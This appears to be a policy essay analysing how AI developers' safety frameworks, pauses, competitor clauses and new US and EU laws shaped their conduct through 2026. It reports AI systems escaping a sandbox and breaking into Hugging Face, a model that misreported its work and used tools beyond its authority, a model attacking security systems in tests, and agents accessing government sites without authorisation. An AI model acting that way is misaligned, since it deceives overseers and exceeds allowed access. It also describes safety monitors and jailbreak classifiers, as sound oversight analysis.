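OpenAI has since added rules for training, where the Preparedness Framework required relatively little. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of its more capable models while they use tools during training and testing. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic's policy contains no comparable deadline. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing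 power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI announced these rules outside its Preparedness Framework and said it would revise the framework to bring them together. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a certain kind of major training run. OpenAI was still writing the framework for these documents, and called the most rigorous version an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

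OpenAI gave two main reasons for tightening its rules in August: a security incident involving Hugging Face, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the next month. The company did not mention Anthropic's policy.

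## Have the frameworks changed what developers did?

Anthropic and OpenAI have spent money, inconvenienced users and slowed some of their work to follow their own frameworks. The clearest examples are the safeguards they added against biological weapons in 2025 and OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026. OpenAI went further that September and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it probably did so under a standard that is not in its framework.

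### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below its threshold for chemical and biological weapons to need only the basic ASL-2 protections. But the model had improved on some related tests, so Anthropic decided to prepare the stricter ASL-3 protections for its next leading model, whether or not that model needed them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It wanted to be ready and expected to need practice with the protections.

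Anthropic released its next leading model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025. The model did clearly better on the tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not establish whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied ASL-3. It released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 at the same time.

Anthropic called its decision to activate ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 a precaution. But *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company's policy required the stricter standard for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had made no such finding for Opus 4, so it had less choice than the word "precaution" implies.

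The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. Anthropic listed prohibited, clearly acceptable and borderline uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences, because making a weapon would take many questions over a long period. Someone who tricked the model into giving one commonly available fact would gain little.

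Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. One required two people to authorise access. Another limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are a large file, this would give security staff time to notice someone copying them. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 28 hours.

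These protections placed a burden on both Anthropic and its users. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a research version used 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic described the extra computing for the version it launched as "moderate" and accepted that it would still block some legitimate questions. Biologists and others with legitimate reasons to ask could apply for exemptions, but Anthropic had to vet their organisations first. Anthropic later called the burden of compliance reasonable, and its preparations apparently allowed it to launch Opus 4 without a delay.

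### Did OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about their own models within three months:

| Date in 2025 | Model | What the developer concluded | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | Below the High threshold for biological weapons, but getting close | A monitor that blocks dangerous biological and chemical requests |
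| 22 May | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold | Classifiers and stronger security |
| 17 July | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | No definitive proof, but treated as High | A two-stage monitor and other High safeguards |
| 1 August | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Had reached a warning level set below the threshold | Extra safeguards, described in much less detail |

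OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, the report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes the first stage as a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology. The second is a slower reasoning model that checks whether the answer would be dangerous. This is close to Anthropic's approach, and OpenAI was also acting on a danger it could not rule out.

OpenAI was probably not simply copying Anthropic's May decision, because it had already put a biological monitor on o3 and o4-mini the month before. In February 2025, it had also warned that its models were on the verge of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic's research on classifiers came out before both the warning and the monitor, so it may have influenced the monitor's design, but OpenAI also had its own test results to respond to.

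The companies also shared a source of advice. Biosecurity specialists helped Anthropic work out how someone might misuse Claude. Some of this work took place at a meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. People who had heard the same experts describe the same dangers might well have chosen similar safeguards.

The best explanation for why several companies added biological safeguards in 2025 is that their models became good at biology at about the same time, and each company had already promised to act when that happened. By influencing its rivals' frameworks, Anthropic may have helped ensure that they had a biological threshold to apply, but its own activation of ASL-3 probably had little effect on whether they applied it. At most, it showed them that a company could add such safeguards and keep selling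 its best model.

### What OpenAI gave up in August 2026

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model rated Critical. No model had received that rating before Astra, OpenAI's most capable model in the summer of 2026.

Astra's rating came soon after a serious accident in which agents built on other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described an unreleased model escaping its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restored this access in stages. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking.

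For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well, on the models it was preparing for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold in September. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The security measures also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that a limited group of organisations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days.

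This is the strongest case of a rival slowing down to meet a rule in its own framework, though OpenAI had other reasons to act. It would have had to fix its research systems after the accident regardless of its framework. It was also under political pressure. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced the slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down. The framework's own effect is easiest to see in OpenAI's decision on 7 August, once it thought Astra might be Critical, to extend monitoring from training and testing to every internal use of the model with tools.

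### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model wrote better than its predecessors and was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI cancelled the release on 28 September. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model for safety reasons.

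Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model the company had delayed "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to exceed its authority, by carrying on without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

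Jain did not say in that statement where the bar was or which document set it. The evidence suggests that it was mainly a standard for alignment, or whether a model does what people intend, and was separate from the Preparedness Framework. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, such as hack a well-defended system, whereas Jain objected to how GPT-6.1 Astra tended to behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one chapter on alignment, including tests of honesty and of obeying restrictions, and another on preparedness. OpenAI had also put its August rules for training outside the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered the original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

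But the framework may have played some part. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards for a model as good at hacking as Astra had to protect against the model's own unauthorised actions as well as malicious users. Under that rule, it would have been harder to justify releasing a successor equally good at hacking but more inclined to exceed its instructions. OpenAI could have tried to compensate with closer monitoring, so the rule alone would not necessarily have stopped the release.

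OpenAI had also become stricter over the summer. After the Hugging Face accident, it built a test to see whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, tried to do so in 56% of attempts without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This made it harder for OpenAI to defend a successor that behaved worse than Astra, even one that might have passed a few months earlier.

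Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was expensive, but OpenAI lost less than the headlines implied because its customers still had GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published a safety report for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the new model was rated Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical dangers, so OpenAI was still willing to release models with dangerous capabilities. It also had a commercial reason to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, since few businesses want an agent that misreports its work.

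Nothing OpenAI said suggests it was following Anthropic's example. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Its executives were also about to attend a White House event on AI. These events explain the timing of the cancellation much better than Anthropic's 2023 policy does.

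### Late reports and hurried tests

Developers normally publish a system card or a similar report when they release a model. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the company tested the model as its framework says it should. In 2025, three leading companies released important models before publishing a report, and OpenAI released one with no report at all:

| Model | Available | Safety report | Delay |
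|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a report because it was not a frontier model, and Google described the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, although people could use it just as they could use a finished version. Both explanations show how a company can avoid an obligation by choosing what to call a product. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit.

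xAI published its report on Grok 4 six weeks after launch. The report described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons, and its lateness doesn't prove that xAI skipped its tests. But until it came out, the public couldn't check what xAI had done before launch, and any warning in it would have come too late to affect the release.

Testers have also had less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, down from months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which is plausible for tests with fixed questions but less so for experts looking for unexpected dangers. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) mentions accusations that the company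 had lowered its standards to release models faster. It also mentions a court brief in which 12 former employees warned that a planned restructuring would encourage OpenAI to cut more corners.

Anthropic has made smaller mistakes. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one set of tests three days later than its policy required. The delay was trivial, but Anthropic noticed it, so the company was evidently checking its work against the policy.

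xAI's thresholds have no clear link to its release decisions, so even a complete set of tests might not have affected a launch. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model widely inside the company before doing so, instead of afterwards.

### The problem of compliance that nobody sees

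A company that takes its framework seriously may never have to pause. If it sees its models approaching a threshold and builds the safeguards in time, it can release the next model on schedule, as Anthropic apparently did with Opus 4. A company that ignores its framework will also release on schedule, so outsiders cannot tell the two apart by looking only for pauses.

The absence of a visible pause is weak evidence of bad faith, as an invented example shows. Suppose we initially think a company is equally likely to apply its framework or ignore it. Suppose also that 80% of companies that apply their frameworks never visibly pause, along with all of those that ignore them. If we then see no pause, the probability that the company applies its framework falls only from 50% to 44% (0.8 ÷ 1.8).

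Evidence of preparation is much more useful. If 60% of the companies that apply their frameworks can show they tested new safeguards before they needed them, but only 10% of the others can, finding such evidence would raise the probability that a company applies its framework from 50% to 86% (0.6 ÷ 0.7). Anthropic has some evidence of this kind. Before it launched Opus 4, it put the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paid outside researchers to find ways past them. It also treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently because their test results differed, which a company would have little reason to do if its thresholds didn't affect its decisions.

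This still does not establish what Anthropic would have done without a policy. It might have added classifiers anyway, because it feared lawsuits or because its staff worry about biological weapons. Anthropic says it added them because of its policy, and the classifiers' narrow focus on the danger named in the policy supports this. But only internal records could show whether managers had wanted to spend the money on something else.

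A visible pause can be just as misleading. Before the Hugging Face accident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. It had to pause partly because it had not built enough safeguards beforehand. Judging companies only by how often they pause would give OpenAI more credit for August 2026 than Anthropic for May 2025, although Anthropic had prepared earlier.

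## What happened to promises to pause when competition grew?

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready for a more dangerous model. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had tied some of their obligations to other companies' behaviour about a year earlier, so those changes were not a response to the withdrawal. If one company's restraint can spread, its loosening might still spread to rivals that borrowed from its framework.

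### Who loosened first?

A competitor clause lets a developer's obligations rise or fall with what its rivals do. Most of the early ones allowed the developer to do less:

| Date | Developer | What the clause allows | Key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Weaker safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones and seriously endangers the world | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
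| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Leaving out some measures if other developers do not take them | "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| February 2025 | Meta | Fewer safeguards if people could do the same harm without Meta's model | "uniquely enable" |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | "we may adjust our requirements" |
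| February 2026 | Anthropic | Going ahead without the measures it recommends for the whole industry | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

Meta's clause is easy to miss because it is part of the company's definition of danger. Under that definition, if a rival's model already gives a terrorist the same help, Meta's model does not "uniquely enable" the attack. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in its 2023 policy.

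OpenAI attached the most conditions. Before weakening a safeguard in response to a rival, it must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than that rival.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite cannot have caused the exit clauses that its rivals wrote in 2025, but Anthropic had an exit clause before they did. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's 2024 clause in its trigger and its requirement to be open about the risk, so OpenAI may have borrowed it along with other parts of the framework. The companies were also competing harder with one another, which gave each a reason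 to want an exit clause whether or not a rival had one.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises unconditionally to stop if it cannot meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

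Anthropic's recommendations for AI developers differ most from its plan for itself when it comes to AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither malicious employees nor even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The developer would probably also need controls that bind its own chief executive. Anthropic's plan for itself consists mainly of monitoring, testing and security research, and it could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends. The old policy required Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, but the new one allows it to explain the shortfall and continue.

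Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which it grades its own progress. It calls these goals "not hard commitments", but says it will try not to lower one simply because it has failed to reach it. One goal was to get better at bypassing its own filters for chemical and biological weapons than all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This work is useful, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would give up a model launch to meet a goal.

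The rewrite also introduced Anthropic's regular Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August devotes more than 60 pages just to the danger of misaligned models in high-stakes settings. If the overall danger from the industry's models is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish extra analysis. This must cover how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

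Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, but none of the revisions restored the promise to pause. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4, from July, as the latest. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The current text adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when no rule requires it.

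### When rivals' conduct binds Anthropic

An appendix to the current policy describes three scenarios in which Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

In the first scenario, Anthropic is in the lead. It has developed or is about to develop a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This is a promise to burn a lead, in Carlsmith's phrase. If Anthropic stops believing that it is significantly ahead, it may resume work even if it still cannot make that argument.

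In the second, competitors have strong safety measures, and Anthropic has strong evidence that *every* competitor with a highly capable model, or one coming soon, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and delay its own work until it does. A single careless competitor releases it from this duty. If, for illustration, there were four relevant rivals and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence that each one is safe, it would have a 41% chance of obtaining such evidence for all four (0.8⁴).

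The third scenario, "general upleveling", comes closest to requiring imitation. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but does not have to delay anything. OpenAI's monitoring of models during training might qualify. OpenAI has published roughly what the monitoring costs, so Anthropic could estimate whether its own cost would be low enough for the rule to apply.

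The first-mover reply usually casts Anthropic as the leader, but these rules oblige it to follow. They could keep Anthropic from being the most careless developer in a careful industry, but they would do less to change an industry that was already careless. In Granovetter's terms, the second scenario gives Anthropic the highest possible threshold, since it has to act only after all its relevant rivals have. If every developer adopted that rule, they might all stay cautious once they were cautious, but none would have to go first. Only the first scenario requires Anthropic to act alone, and only when it is in the best position to do so.

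### How much can one company know about another?

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies, and will have to use its judgment. This problem became more pressing in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but together suggest that Anthropic may soon have a model to which the first two scenarios apply.

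Anthropic would then need to know how close its rivals were. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is about to build a comparable model, so the first scenario will seldom apply.

METR had extensive access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible precaution in a race, but the same information might help a rival with similar rules decide whether to slow down.

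Even evaluators who see a company's evidence can disagree with the company, and a competitor would have far less evidence to judge from. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, contrary to Anthropic's view.

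Outside evaluators could make conditional promises easier to use, because they can publish a verdict without revealing the confidential information behind it. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk despite the redactions. Amodei describes evaluators with employee-like access as the key to verifying any agreement to slow down. The second scenario would only work, though, if every relevant competitor gave evaluators access.

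### Was Anthropic right to withdraw the promise?

Anthropic blamed ambiguous tests and a political climate hostile to regulation, but its strongest reason was that some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

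A company that promises to stop until it can do something impossible has in effect promised to stop indefinitely. But in 2023 Anthropic planned for a costly pause by committing to manage its finances so that it could afford one. Its new reasoning is more about whether pausing would help if nobody else paused than whether it could afford to, though it already faced competition when it made the 2023 commitment.

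Many people had understood the original promise as binding, and Anthropic's staff had encouraged them to. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, defended such policies in the October 2023 post *RSPs are pauses done right*. Karnofsky expected the rewrite to upset people who thought Anthropic had been "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepted that it had been easy to get that impression. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. That is true, but a revision clause makes a promise much weaker, and many readers had paid less attention to the clause than to the promise.

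Withdrawing the promise to pause also makes similar promises from other developers harder to believe, because people now have reason to wonder whether those will be dropped too as the threshold approaches. A pause commitment is useful to rivals and governments only if they expect the company to keep it when doing so becomes a heavy burden. Anthropic did introduce its stricter biological safeguards in 2025, when its policy required them and the burden was reasonable. But it dropped the more demanding promise before reaching the higher levels, where keeping it might have been very burdensome.

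Williams and Freund think that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. This is a good argument for changing the text once Anthropic had decided not to pause alone, but it does less to justify that decision. They also say that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. They hoped that rivals would adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps too.

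OpenAI, at least, does not appear to have used Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken its own commitments. It has since made its rules stricter, though the Hugging Face accident explains this better than loyalty to a norm. Its commitment to halt development at the Critical level, subject to its own competitor clause, has outlasted the promise Anthropic made first.

### Offers to slow down together

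In 2026, AI companies increasingly offered to slow down together instead of alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers in June calling for a global slowdown. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that both companies released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public in the same fortnight. The companies may still be sincere, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so by itself, as in a stag hunt. But a company with no intention of slowing down could make the same call, since doing so requires little sacrifice.

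On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask their employers to stop first.

Amodei took up the phrase in September. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development, and because of the Hugging Face accident, which he thought every leading developer should treat as if it had happened to them. He argued that coordinated limits on the pace of progress would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

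Rivals quickly supported that proposal. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026), the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined the call for a slowdown. None of Anthropic's more demanding practices had won such wide agreement, but this plan required no company to slow down unless others did. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down.

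The proposal also led chatbot subscribers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI, on 18 September. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers regarded the leaders' public support for slowing down as an unlawful agreement among competitors. Amodei had recognised that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult, and had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives companies a reason to avoid discussing how far each would slow down if the others did. They would need to know this for conditional restraint to work.

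### What Anthropic did without waiting

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also taken some steps alone. It had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's safeguards. It had also postponed full internal use of another model and paused general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the training delay had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

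A six-week delay is a real constraint if rivals are only a few months behind, and the appendix on competitors did not obviously require it. After withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic therefore showed more restraint than its written policy required. It is harder to establish how much the delay cost the company. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so customers already had a new model, and its share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what falling behind would cost, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company for slowing down.

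Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It can keep using its older models for research in the meantime. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and in the same essay he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days for each generation wholly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that Claude might need six more generations to reach a critical level of ability once AI begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the waiting period Amodei recommended. However, the shorter wait is easier for a rival to match, and Anthropic may lengthen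 it later.

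## Has law made the copied practices binding?

California requires its largest AI developers to publish frontier safety frameworks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can show they have done so. A developer that publishes a framework because the law requires it is no longer following a rival's example, though that example may still have mattered if lawmakers based their rules on it.

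### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each company must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, security and the dangers of using models internally.

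A company must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the day it releases the model. In 2025, Google and xAI each released an important model weeks before publishing its report. A large developer that did this now with a model above the computing threshold would risk a penalty. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects safety staff who report serious dangers.

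New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now repeats most of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced its text. New York requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", gives them less time than SB 53 does to report incidents, and requires them to file statements about their ownership. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

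| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with full enforcement powers a year later |
| Framework | Public | Public | Sent to the EU's AI Office by companies that signed the Code |
| Report on each model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Sent to the AI Office, normally by release |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
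| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million (0.005% of sales), while the EU's maximum would be $600 million (3%).

The American laws may also miss important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. If that count includes later fine-tuning, as the legal count does, SB 53 does not require a report on those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition.

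### How a weak framework can satisfy the law

SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, but sets no minimum safety level for models. The company chooses its own thresholds and only has to describe them.

Suppose a developer's framework under SB 53 treats a model as dangerous only if it can design a new pandemic virus without human help. Staff will test for this with 20 questions before each release, and if the model answers all of them correctly, the chief executive will consider what safeguards are appropriate. The framework also includes a vague paragraph on each of the other matters listed in the law. The next model answers 19 questions correctly and gives novices substantial help with an existing virus. The company releases it without filters and publishes the score. The company has followed its framework, and SB 53 gives the state no obvious way to object unless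 the company misled people about the risk.

Now suppose a rival promises to let outside experts attack its safeguards for 30 days before each release, but launches a model after 28. It has broken its own framework, so California could fine it, even though the model is much safer.

Making frameworks binding gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it gave other reasons, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the law played a part. SB 53 allows such changes but makes them more visible, since a company must publish a justification within 30 days of any important change to its framework.

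The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The EU comes closer to requiring a level of safety. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address, including biological weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code lets each company decide which risks are acceptable, but the company must justify its decision and must not go ahead if the risks fail its own test. The Commission can also evaluate models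 directly. In California, the developer with the 20 questions could publish its score and carry on, but in Europe it would have to persuade a regulator that it had reduced the risk.

### Did the voluntary frameworks shape the laws?

In one of SB 53's opening findings, California's legislature wrote that major developers have "already voluntarily established" frameworks as "an industry best practice". New York repeated the passage almost word for word. Senator Scott Wiener, the California bill's author, named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies with voluntary commitments in a press release, *What They Are Saying*, and said that SB 53 "codifies" those commitments.

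SB 53 also follows the if-then approach that ARC Evals and Anthropic promoted in 2023. But its term, "frontier AI framework", is closer to the language of the Seoul summit than to Anthropic's. Wiener also credited no company with going first. This evidence supports Anthropic's claim that frameworks like its own informed the law, but it does not show how much credit Anthropic deserves.

Other people also shaped SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says the main amendments to SB 53 drew on the group's recommendations. The advocacy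 groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the law takes that approach because companies hold much of the technical expertise. It relies on them to design their own precautions, while government bodies check their claims. The report adds that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. It also discloses that one author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's group, now works at Anthropic, and that one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

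So the idea reached New York partly through another state's statute. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. Hochul had complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Copying California met that objection and spared companies two conflicting sets of rules. New York's law could therefore end up with the same structure without companies there imitating Anthropic.

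In Europe, the Code is the main text that resembles the companies' own frameworks. Its signatories write a "Safety and Security Framework" that sorts risks into tiers and sets out the safeguards for each. The duty to assess and reduce serious risks comes from the AI Act, which EU negotiators agreed on in early December 2023, when only Anthropic had published a framework. The companies' example therefore probably had more influence on how developers comply than on the decision to regulate them.

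### Who supported the rules

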